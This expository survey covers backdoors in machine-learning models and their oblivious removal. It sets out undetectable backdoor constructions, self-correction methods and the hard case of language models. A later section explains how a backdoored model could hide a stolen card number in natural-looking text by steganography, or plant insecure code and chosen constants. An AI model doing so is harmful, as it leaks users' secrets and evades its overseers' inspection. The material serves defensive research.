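# Removing Backdoors from Language Models and Agents Without Finding Them

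## What is a backdoor, and how could one be removed without being found?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs an attacker chooses. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The trigger is the feature of an input that sets off the behaviour. In the simplest attacks, it is a single odd word, which a filter could block. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists subtler triggers from the literature on language models: a sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern spread over many words. A filter is little use against these because the attacker can always write another sentence in the same style.

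Training a model takes data, hardware and expertise that few organisations have, so most use a model that somebody else trained. The supplier, or anyone who tampered with the training data or the finished weights (the numbers that training adjusts), may have put a backdoor in it. Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. This has led to the idea of oblivious mitigation, a procedure that neutralises any backdoor without first testing whether there is one or finding its trigger. Researchers have proved that such procedures exist for some simple classifiers and regression tasks. Much less is known for language models, which write text, and for agents, which are language models that take a sequence of actions through tools.

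### The tax-filing example

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. Suppose the IRS, the US tax authority, wants a model to screen tax filings for fraud. A human auditor examines the filings the model flags, and the rest go through without further examination. The IRS lacks the skill to build the model, so it hires a company called Eve, which delivers a classifier that is right on 90% of filings drawn at random from the population.

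Eve has also planted a backdoor. It might be a secret list of favoured people whose filings always pass, with a second list of people whom the IRS will probably audit. Or it might be a service for tax evaders. In that case, for every fraudulent filing, some tiny change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", makes the model mark it as honest. Finding that change takes a secret key, and Eve sells the changes one at a time.

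Testing for accuracy does not help the IRS, because the doctored filings are so rare that a random sample will almost never contain one. A classifier that is right 90% of the time also makes enough errors for Eve to place some where she wants them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues base their general definition on the fact that many functions reach any given level of accuracy. They define a backdoor as a procedure that adversarially selects one of these functions. They maintain that this covers all current and future attacks, which seems fair for classifiers, since the definition does not specify how the trigger works or how the attacker planted it.

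### What inspection cannot find

For years, researchers published backdoor attacks and detectors in turn, but neither side could prove much. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved theorems instead. In its setting, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier $h$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$, and a dishonest one produces a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. Anyone holding the key can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the inspector has black-box access, which covers only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which also includes its weights and code.

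The black-box theorem covers every classifier. Its construction uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can verify the signature but nobody else can forge it. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer; otherwise the answer stands. An inspector who only sends queries will never find a valid signature, because that would amount to forging one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. An inspector who opens the model may well notice the checker, but still cannot produce an input that triggers it.

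White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for a restricted class of models. Their main case is the random Fourier features classifier, a network with one hidden layer that computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Training sets only the outer weights $w_i$. The vectors $g_i$ are fixed, and are normally drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The attacker instead draws them from a distribution that looks Gaussian in every direction except that of a secret key $k$, along which the values $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ bunch close to half-integers. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and so of the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain lattice problems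 that post-quantum encryption relies on. The attacker can follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get this backdoor's key, a weakness the signature version lacks. The backdoor is not hard to build, though. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python libraries, which shows that an attacker needs no special cryptographic software. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests, but passing a handful of tests is weak evidence of undetectability, which rests on the proof.

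Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave a second white-box construction, for networks with one hidden layer of another common type (ReLU). Neither construction resembles a modern deep network, where training adjusts every layer and may erase a pattern hidden in the initial randomness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend such results to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their attacker gains a different ability, to find distant inputs that the network maps to almost the same output, but the backdoor is undetectable even to inspectors with unlimited computing power, up to a small error that shrinks as the first layer compresses more. They also mention work that hides backdoors in a class of language models using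 program obfuscation, though this is far from practical.

A backdoor is undetectable if the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a clean one. This definition requires a distribution of clean models, but a large pretrained network has no natural distribution of clean versions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs one by adding calibrated Gaussian noise to the weights of a single benign model. Defenders also need a clean distribution to define what counts as removing a backdoor.

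### Washing hands

None of these theorems rules out removing a backdoor. Or Zamir, who proved the 2022 results with Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, made this point in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) by comparing removal to using hand sanitizer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, who credit Zamir, compare it to hand-washing. People can't see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

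The analogy holds exactly for one version of the signature backdoor, in which the checker reads the signature from the last few coordinates of the input. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, observe that a defender can overwrite those coordinates with random values before every query. No signature survives this, so the backdoor never fires, and the defender never learns whether the model contained one. This works only because the defender knows where this construction keeps its signature.

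Training a suspect model a little further, a cruder kind of washing, can fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for any neural network there is another, one layer deeper and of similar size, that computes exactly the same function. Gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves this second network unchanged, whatever the training objective. If an attacker delivers that version, the backdoor survives further training by gradient descent. Anyone who proposes a way of washing a model therefore has to show that it works against an attacker who knows the method.

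Removing a backdoor is also a different task from reconstructing its trigger, as Kaneko says explicitly. Kaneko proves that if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with white-box access can reconstruct it from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can do this by repeating the attacker's training run, which learned the condition from such examples. This limits attackers who can only poison data, but the defender needs examples labelled as triggered or not, and a defender who does not know whether there is a backdoor will not usually have them.

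### What counts as a clean model

A proof of removal needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on checking whether the backdoor is gone, since that check may be impossible. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by comparison with a model that the attacker never touched.

Write $\mathcal D$ for the population distribution, the source of inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$. The loss of a model $f$ is its error rate,

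$$L_{\mathcal D}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}[f(x)\neq y].$$

The defender settles on a canonical distribution $\mathcal G^{\mathrm{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}$ of clean models, which may depend on $\mathcal D$ but not on the suspect model. One choice is the range of models that the defender's own honest training would produce. A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model $\tilde f$ and draw labelled samples from $\mathcal D$. It is secure if, for every $\tilde f$ with $L_{\mathcal D}(\tilde f)\le\varepsilon_0$, its output $g$ meets two conditions:

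- **Accuracy.** $L_{\mathcal D}(g)\le\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.
- **Security.** The distribution of $g$ is almost the same as $\mathcal G^{\mathrm{ideal}}_{\mathcal D}$. In the strictest version, no event has probabilities under the two distributions that differ by more than a negligible amount.

The canonical distribution is fixed before Eve chooses her model, and the guarantee must hold for every sufficiently accurate model she could deliver. A clean model and a backdoored one lead to practically the same result, so Eve's choice has almost no influence on what the IRS ends up using. In *Backdoors in ML*, notes from the same MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) express this in the usual terms of cryptography, saying that a simulator that never sees the suspect model could have produced almost the same answers.

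A canonical model still gets some filings wrong, perhaps as many as Eve's did, but Eve no longer decides which ones. Where the answers are numbers, a looser version of the definition requires only that each prediction fall within some distance $\delta$ of the canonical one, which can leave the attacker some influence within that margin.

The definition so far would allow a trivial mitigator that discards the suspect model and trains a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore require mitigation to use significantly fewer resources than training a new model. This is one reason to separate global mitigation, which produces a whole clean model, from local mitigation, which produces the clean answer for a single input. Local mitigation can use far fewer resources, but the defender has to repeat it for every query.

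The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test with on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled samples. It also requires the population distribution to have a suitable structure, such as labels that nearly follow a linear function of the input. The defender usually has to assume this structure. Eve may choose the model and the filing under attack, but she cannot control which filings in the country are fraudulent.

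No method with only black-box access can do without the second precondition, so every removal theorem applies only to some kind of data. Suppose that Eve is honest and the model is perfect. Mitigation is then ordinary learning from labelled samples, except that the mitigator can also request the label of any input. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that this ability gives essentially no advantage to a learner that must cope with every distribution, so mitigation could not use fewer resources than training afresh. The ability can help a great deal when the data has structure. For example, parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of the input bits is odd, are believed to be infeasible to learn from noisy random samples but are easy to learn when the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled.

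### From labels to language

Several kinds of defence might extend oblivious mitigation to language models. Self-correction computes the answer for one input from the model's answers on random inputs. Randomized smoothing queries the model on many random variations of an input and returns the most common answer. Other defences combine several models, in the hope that no attacker controls enough of them. Still others retrain the suspect model to erase a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

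All of them face the problem that text is discrete. As Collins and colleagues note, the random Fourier backdoor assumes that adding a vector to an input gives another meaningful input. The self-correction methods for linear and polynomial functions query the model at random points on a line through the input, and a sentence has no such line. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, that is, whether the answer to one prompt can be computed from the answers to random ones.

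The outputs are open-ended too. The error rate above measures how often $f(x)$ differs from $y$, but a request for a covering letter has no single $y$. Two clean models will almost never write the same letter, and if fifty models each write a different one, a vote can't choose between them.

With language models and agents, the defender may also be unable to list the outputs that would count as harmful, let alone compare them with a correct one. Eve needed to flip one label, from fraud to not fraud, and the IRS knew in advance what the dangerous mistake would look like. But a backdoored coding assistant might return a program that runs correctly and contains a security hole, and an agent might do its damage through a series of steps that each look routine.

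## How does self-correction remove backdoors from a classifier?

Self-correction is a way of getting the right answer on every input from a program that is right on most of them. Computer scientists developed it around 1990 to cope with bugs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises the original method, by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, which tests a program and, if it passes, corrects it. The tax authority is in much the same position as someone with a buggy program, except that Eve chooses which inputs her model gets wrong.

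### The faulty calculator

Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some large $n$, so results wrap round to 0 when they reach $n$, but it gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. In the MIT lecture that Alam and Saalmann wrote up, a user wants to compute 595 + 1431 and worries that the calculator will get this sum wrong. The user picks a random number $r$, asks for $595+r$ and $1431-r$, and then asks the calculator to add the two results. If $r$ is 300, the last step is 895 + 1131, which also equals 2026. The user repeats this with a new random $r$ each time and takes the most common answer.

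Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a version of this example in which the errors are random and independent. All three steps are then right about 61% of the time, so the correct total soon wins the vote, and the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

Against Eve, the trick fails. The two numbers in the last step always add up to 2026, so she need only corrupt the pairs with that total, which make up one in $n$ of all pairs. The defence has to make every query random on its own. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives a simple example from the computer scientist Richard Lipton, which replaces $P(x)$ by

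$$P'(x)=P(x+r)-P(r).$$

This works for any function where applying it to a sum gives the sum of its outputs. For the calculator, the user shifts both numbers by independent random amounts $r$ and $s$, asks for $(595+r)+(1431+s)$ and for $r+s$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The user has to shift and subtract by some trusted means, which is easy when the suspect program is a machine-learning model. Each query is a uniformly random pair of numbers, so it has at most a 15% chance of hitting an error, wherever Eve put the errors, and both answers are right at least 70% of the time.

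Functions that allow this are randomly self-reducible. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, define the property by means of query functions $q_1,\dots,q_k$ and a recovery function $p$, which must satisfy

$$f(x)=p\big(x,r,f(u_1),\dots,f(u_k)\big),\qquad u_i=q_i(x,r).$$

When $r$ is uniformly random, each $u_i$ must also be uniformly random, whatever $x$ is. The queries may depend on one another, but no single query contains any information about $x$.

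### Polynomials over a finite field

The same idea works for polynomials, using points on a line. Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_1x_2 \pmod{11},$$

which has 121 possible inputs. The correct value at $(2,5)$ is $4+10=14$, or 3 modulo 11. Suppose Eve's model computes $f$ everywhere except at $(2,5)$, where it returns something else.

The defender picks a random direction, say $(1,3)$, and queries the model at three points on the line $(2+t,\,5+3t)$:

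| $t$ | Point modulo 11 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8) | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 3) | 7 |

Along this line, $f$ is a quadratic polynomial $p(t)$, and three values determine a quadratic. The target is at $t=0$, and every quadratic satisfies $p(0)=3p(1)-3p(2)+p(3)$. So

$$f(2,5)=3\cdot 0-3\cdot 5+7=-8\equiv 3 \pmod{11}.$$

The defender has the right answer without ever querying the bad point.

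For a polynomial of degree $d$, the method takes $d+1$ queries. Alam and Saalmann cite *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) for this method. They require the model to be wrong on at most $1/(3(d+1))$ of all inputs. Each answer then has at most that chance of being wrong, so all $d+1$ answers are right with probability at least 2/3.

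Here $d=2$, so the limit is one input in nine, which allows Eve 13 errors. Suppose she corrupts $(2,5)$ and twelve other points. Each of the twelve can spoil at most three directions, one for each value of $t$. The direction $(0,0)$ is also bad because every point it gives is $(2,5)$ itself. At most 37 of the 121 directions are therefore bad. The other 84 all give 3, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh directions and takes the most common answer. Eve may know the method, but she has to place her errors before the defender draws a direction.

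The model has to be a fixed function. If Eve ran it as an online service that stored earlier queries, she could work out the target from two points on the line and then corrupt the third answer.

The method is also efficient. Learning a polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables requires finding roughly $n^d$ coefficients, whereas the defender only reconstructs a polynomial in one variable, which has $d+1$.

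### Linear functions of real numbers

The inputs to most machine-learning models are real numbers, which don't wrap around, and the models' answers can be slightly wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues start with regression tasks in which the correct label is close to a linear function of $n$ features. They assume the inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region, such as a ball.

Lipton's trick breaks down here. If $x^*$ is the target and $u$ is a random point in the region, $x^*-u$ may lie outside it, where the accuracy test says nothing about the model. Even when it lies inside, its distribution depends on $x^*$, which the attacker chooses. The defender needs two points that are each uniform over the region but lie on a line with $x^*$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues obtain them by a procedure they call correlated sampling:

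1. Draw a point $x$ uniformly from the region.
2. Draw the segment that starts at $x^*$, passes through $x$ and ends at the edge of the region. Call its length $t$.
3. Choose a second point $x'$ on the segment, at a distance $r$ from $x^*$ drawn with probability density $n r^{n-1}/t^n$.

They prove that $x'$ is also uniformly distributed over the whole region. The density of $x'$ along a line from the target has to grow with distance, because these lines fan out and points farther along them represent more of the region. Choosing $x'$ uniformly along the segment would put too many second points near the target in high dimensions. For example, if the region is a ball of radius 1 and the target is its centre, half of the second points would fall within distance 1/2 of the centre. That inner ball contains only $2^{-n}$ of the volume, which is less than a millionth when $n=20$. Eve could corrupt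 all of it without any noticeable loss of accuracy and so control half of the second queries.

The defender now extrapolates a straight line back to the target. If $x$ and $x'$ are at distances $r$ and $r'$, the estimate is

$$g=(1-\lambda)\tilde f(x)+\lambda\tilde f(x'),\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{r-r'}.$$

For an exactly linear model, $g$ equals the value at $x^*$. But in high dimensions, both points tend to lie close together near the far end of the segment. When $n=20$, half of all points lie in its last 3.4%. Extrapolating from two such points magnifies any error in the model's answers by a factor on the order of $n$. The defender therefore discards pairs with $|\lambda|$ above $4n$, which leaves at least one pair in eight on average. The defender then takes the median of the remaining estimates, so that a minority of corrupted ones has little effect.

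The theorem assumes that the linear function and the suspect model are both within $\delta/20n$ of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs. The defender's answer is then within $\delta$ of the linear function at every target, however Eve chose it. The procedure draws $320s$ pairs of points, where $s$ is a security parameter that the defender sets, and fails with probability at most $4e^{-s}$. With $s=20$, it makes at most 12,800 queries and its chance of failure is less than one in a hundred million. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled samples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples at least proportional to $n$.

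The theorem requires a very accurate model. Suppose a model uses 1,000 features to predict the tax a person owes. The theorem guarantees an answer within \$1,000 only if the model is within five cents on 99% of filings and the tax bills themselves are that close to a linear formula.

Eve can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of $\delta$. A second version of the method stops her from pushing it consistently in one direction. It assumes that the labels differ from the linear function only by small, symmetric random noise. The defender compares the model's answers with $s$ correctly labelled samples, estimates the bias that Eve's errors introduce, and subtracts it. The corrected answer is distributed symmetrically around the true value, so it is right on average, although Eve can still affect how widely it varies.

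The defender combines the estimates by splitting them into batches, taking the median of each batch, and averaging the medians. The more usual order, a median of averages, would fail because one huge error can ruin a batch's average, and most batches might contain one. This version uses $s$ samples and $2s$ queries. With $s=\sqrt n\,\ln n$ and large $n$, the error grows only from $\delta/n$ to $\delta/n^{1/10}$, and the defender needs fewer samples than learning would require.

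### Polynomials of real numbers

When the labels are close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender uses correlated sampling to draw $d+1$ points on a line through the target, fits a one-variable polynomial to the model's answers, and evaluates it at the target. The defender repeats this on $s$ lines and takes the median of the results. This takes $s(d+1)$ queries and no labelled samples, whereas learning the polynomial from scratch takes $n^{\Omega(d)}$ samples, where the exponent grows at least linearly with $d$.

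Errors grow far more than in the linear case, by a factor of $O(nd^2)^d$. The points are again close together at the far end of the segment, sometimes only about $1/(40nd^2)$ apart, and fitting a polynomial of degree $d$ involves dividing by $d$ such gaps. For a quadratic in 100 features, the proof requires the model to be about four billion times as accurate as the answer the proof guarantees. Tighter analysis might reduce the constants, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of $n^{\Omega(d)}$ is unavoidable in a closely related problem, where the defender must recover the true polynomial's value at the target.

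Their argument compares two polynomials on the unit ball, for even $d$:

$$h_0(x)=0,\qquad h_1(x)=\big(1-\|x\|^2\big)^{d/2}.$$

The two polynomials differ by 1 at the centre of the ball, but nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface, where $h_1$ is tiny. $h_1$ is below $n^{-d/4}$ on all but a fraction $e^{-\sqrt n/2}$ of the ball. For example, with $n=10{,}000$ and $d=4$, the polynomials differ by less than 0.0001 on all but a fraction of about $2\times10^{-22}$ of inputs.

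Suppose the suspect model always returns 0. It is within $n^{-d/4}$ of both polynomials almost everywhere, so a defender who can query only the model must give the same answer at the centre whichever polynomial is correct. That answer will be wrong by at least 1/2 for one of them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a slightly longer argument covers defenders who also have labelled samples.

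This does not quite prove that backdoor removal needs such accurate models, because the definition of security requires agreement with a canonical model, and the defender could choose the same one for both polynomials. But nobody has shown that this freedom helps, and the method above already meets the stricter requirement.

### Classifiers with large Fourier coefficients

For classifiers with $n$ yes-or-no features, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a global method, which returns a whole clean model. It writes each feature, and the label, as $+1$ or $-1$. For any set $S$ of features, the parity $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the features in $S$. Every function of the features is a weighted sum of parities,

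$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),$$

in which the Fourier coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all inputs. For instance, a majority vote among three features is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$. A function is $\tau$-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value, so the majority vote is 1/2-heavy. The method requires the correct labels to be close to some $\tau$-heavy function and the inputs to be uniformly random.

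The defender first finds the suspect model's large coefficients. Each set of features has one coefficient, and there are $2^n$ sets, too many to check one at a time. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which comes from cryptography, sorts the sets into groups according to which of the first few features they contain. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, discards the groups where the sum is small, and splits the others by the next feature. The squared coefficients of a classifier add up to 1, so at most about $4/\tau^2$ groups can survive each round, and after $n$ rounds each surviving group is a single set.

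The algorithm estimates a group's total by querying the model on pairs of inputs that match on all the features it has not yet considered. Each input in a pair is uniformly random on its own, as in the line method. A random sample would almost never contain such a pair, so the algorithm must be able to choose its queries.

Eve can't influence the resulting list of sets. If her model is accurate enough, each of its coefficients is within $\tau/3$ of the heavy function's. A coefficient that should be at least $\tau$ is then at least $2\tau/3$, and one that should be zero is at most $\tau/3$, so a cut-off between these values gives the same list for every such model. The defender then discards the model's coefficients and re-estimates those on the list by averaging $y\,\chi_S(x)$ over new labelled samples. The clean classifier returns the sign of the sum of the $\chi_S(x)$, weighted by these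 estimates. Because it uses only the list from Eve's model, the method satisfies the strictest version of the security definition.

If the suspect model's error rate is at most $\varepsilon_0$ and the defender will accept an error rate of $\varepsilon_1$, the method needs a number of queries polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$, and on the order of $(s+\ln(1/\tau))/(\tau^2\Delta)$ labelled samples. The margin $\Delta=\varepsilon_1-4\varepsilon_0$ must be positive, and $\varepsilon_0$ must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. No coefficient of a classifier can exceed 1, so even in the best case the suspect model must be wrong on no more than 1/144 of inputs, or about 0.7%. Eve's 90%-accurate fraud classifier would not qualify. Some such limit seems unavoidable for this technique, because an attacker allowed errors on the order of $\tau^2$ could delete one coefficient from the model, and the algorithm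 would never find it.

Cleaning a model can still be much faster than learning one from scratch. Decision trees of depth at most $\log_2 n$ are $2/n$-heavy, so the defender can clean a sufficiently accurate model of one in polynomial time. The learning algorithm that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use for comparison takes on the order of $n^{\log n}$ time on a wider class that includes these trees. They also cite a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, from random samples, every function that depends on only $\log n$ of its features.

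### When queries do not help

All of these constructions for real-valued and yes-or-no features assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, but real tax filings are not. A method needs some assumption about the distribution to do better than relearning, because Feldman's theorem rules out any advantage for one that must work on every distribution. The theorem has a short proof that shows why such a method has no advantage.

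A learner that cannot query the true labelling function can still run an algorithm that relies on such queries. It draws a large random sample of labelled examples and runs the algorithm as if the sample were the whole population. Because it has every label in the sample, it can answer the algorithm's queries itself. The sample needs about $(v/\varepsilon^2)\log(v/\varepsilon)$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed and $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The argument fails for algorithms that work only on uniform inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform over the whole region. This exception allows the constructions above to beat relearning.

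Uniform inputs are not enough by themselves. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also consider a function that assigns each string of $n$ bits a random label. Knowing one label doesn't help predict any other, so a defender with $k$ samples and $q$ queries can do no better than store the answers in a table and guess everywhere else. A learner can fill an equally large table with about $2(k+q)$ random samples, provided that $k$ and $q$ are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs. Queries to the suspect model are then no more useful than random samples, up to a constant factor, even if the model is perfect.

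### Towards neural networks

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest, as one direction for further work, finding broader families of functions that are common in real data and allow self-correction. Erata and colleagues have automated part of this search. Their software evaluates a known function at related points, such as $x+r$, $x-r$ and $r$, and looks for an equation that connects the values. When a language model proposed further kinds of query, the software found such equations for 64 of 80 functions.

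One of the 80 is the sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which many neural networks apply to the output of each unit. The software found the first known reduction for it. With $a=\sigma(x+r)$ and $b=\sigma(r)$, the equation simplifies to

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{a(1-b)}{a+b-2ab}.$$

A reduction for one unit does not provide one for a network of millions of units. The search also starts from a function that somebody can already compute, but nobody has a formula for determining whether a tax filing is fraudulent.

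Alam and Saalmann suggest that self-correction might be combined with randomized smoothing. Smoothing needs less structure than self-correction, but it queries the model only near the target, where Eve can corrupt every point without reducing overall accuracy much.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also propose using what the defender knows about the model itself, which is the more relevant of their two proposed directions for neural networks. Their methods treat the model as a black box, although a buyer often has the weights and knows the architecture. Feldman's theorem and the random-label argument apply only to black-box access, so a defender who examines the weights may be able to do better, at least on some tasks. However, Paul Christiano and colleagues have shown, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that even full access to the code is not enough for some functions.

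## What would removal mean when a prompt has many right answers?

The methods in the previous section return a label, a number or a classifier, but they satisfy a more general definition of security. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues state it for any set of possible outputs, so an output could be a letter or a program. They also let the defender choose a dissimilarity function, which measures how far the cleaned model's behaviour is from the canonical distribution. With text, it is hard to make these choices so that the definition rules out harm but an honest model can still satisfy it.

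### Measuring accuracy

The definition applies only to suspect models with a low error rate. For the tax classifier, the error rate was how often the model's answer differed from the correct label. Suppose 1,000 letters would answer a prompt equally well, and the population distribution gives each the same probability. A perfect model, which samples from the same distribution, would match a letter drawn from the population one time in 1,000, so its error rate would be 99.9%.

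Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by assuming a function $h(x,y)$ that equals 0 if $y$ is a valid answer to $x$ and 1 if it is not. A model's error is then the probability that its answer is invalid. Classification is the special case in which every input has exactly one valid answer.

This error is harder to estimate. If a tax filing is correctly labelled, any other label is wrong. But a model's letter may be valid even if it is quite different from the sample letter, so somebody has to grade it, and graders make mistakes.

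Suppose a grader rejects 5% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones. A flawless model would seem to fail 5% of the time, and a model that really fails 1% of the time would seem to fail 5.9% of the time. For a classifier, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labelled samples are enough to estimate the error rate to within $\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor. With an imperfect grader, more samples make the estimate more precise but don't remove the grader's bias. A defender who knew the grader's error rates could correct for them, but Eve can train her model to make the kind of mistake that the grader misses. The grader might then accept nearly all of Eve's bad answers, even if it accepts only 5% of ordinary ones.

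The Fourier method could clean a classifier only if the classifier was wrong on at most 0.7% of inputs. If a method for text needed similar accuracy, this grader could not show that any model was accurate enough.

### Harm that leaves quality unchanged

Even a perfect grader of quality would miss some harm. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that returns files from a shared folder. The assistant writes one that joins the folder's path to whatever file name it receives, and the function returns the right file in every test. But a name that begins with "../" refers to the folder above, so an outsider can use it to read files that were never shared.

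A careful reviewer would catch that flaw. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, mention one that was harder to establish. The US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, in which the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor. The generator uses two public constants, and anyone who knows a secret number relating them can predict its future output after seeing a little of it. Cryptographers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they could not tell from the constants whether anybody knew the number. A backdoored coding assistant could likewise put constants chosen by Eve into a program, and the program would pass every functional test.

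Kalai and colleagues also cite a 1987 result by Fred Cohen as proof that inspection can fail to find vulnerabilities. Cohen showed that no algorithm can correctly decide whether each possible program is a virus. Because this result concerns the hardest cases, it does not imply that any particular vulnerability is undetectable, and reviewers find many real ones.

Stronger theorems exist for steganography, which is hiding a message in innocent-looking content. A simple version shows why inspection fails. Suppose a letter has 54 places where an honest model would choose between two wordings with equal probability. Eve wants her model to leak a 16-digit card number from a confidential document in its prompt. The model writes the number as 54 bits, flips each bit where a secret key has a 1, and uses the results to choose the wordings. If the key is random, each choice looks like a fair coin toss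 to anyone without it. The letter then has exactly the same distribution as an honest one, but Eve can use the key to read the card number from it.

Real models rarely give two wordings equal probability. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2023) covers the general case, where the probabilities can differ. A method of hiding messages is perfectly secure if text with a message has exactly the same distribution as text without one. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the method comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the model's text, meaning a joint distribution of the two that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

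The inspector may have unlimited computing power, but *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) explains that the sender and receiver must share a private key in advance, and that the sender needs a source of randomness the inspector cannot see. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method also gets some bits of the message wrong and needs too much computation for the large vocabularies of language models.

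In the 54-bit example, Eve also needs a new key for every letter, because sending the same number twice under one key would produce the same 54 choices in both letters. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) proves that an inspector with limited computing power and no key cannot distinguish a model's ordinary responses from responses that contain a hidden message, so the message does not affect the quality of the text. The method relies on pseudorandom functions, as *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes. These functions turn a short key into as many random-looking bits as needed. They exist if one-way functions exist, which the signature backdoor also assumes.

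*TrojanStego* (2025) demonstrates such an attack with a language model fine-tuned to leak confidential material from its prompt in natural-looking text, but it has no comparable proof of undetectability.

Both theorems concern an inspector who sees only the text. An inspector who can also compute the probability that each of several models assigns to the text may learn more. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that encodes a secret gives its own coded output a much higher probability than other models do.

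These examples undermine the accuracy precondition. Every filing that Eve's tax classifier got wrong raised its error rate, but hiding a message in a reply does not. Eve could hide one in every reply, and her model would still get a perfect quality score. Self-correction works because random queries mostly reach inputs that the attacker has left alone, and a low error rate no longer guarantees that.

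### Choosing the canonical answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest two canonical distributions. One is a uniform choice among all sufficiently accurate models. This would be an odd way to choose text, because a uniform choice among acceptable letters would nearly always give one close to the maximum length. There are vastly more acceptable long letters than short ones.

The other option is the range of models that the defender's own honest training would produce. This is more natural for text, and the defender need not be able to carry out the training, because the definition requires only that the canonical distribution exist. Honestly trained models sometimes write insecure code, so canonical answers would sometimes be harmful too, but Eve would have no influence over when that happened.

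Whichever distribution the defender picks, the mitigator must reach it from every sufficiently accurate model. Suppose two honest companies sell writing assistants with quite different styles. If the cleaned version of each is within a distance $\mu$ of the canonical distribution, the triangle inequality puts the cleaned versions within $2\mu$ of each other. Cleaning would therefore have to remove nearly everything that distinguishes one assistant from the other, including whatever made the buyer prefer one of them. A buyer of a classifier would lose little, because two good classifiers already agree on most inputs.

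### Measuring closeness

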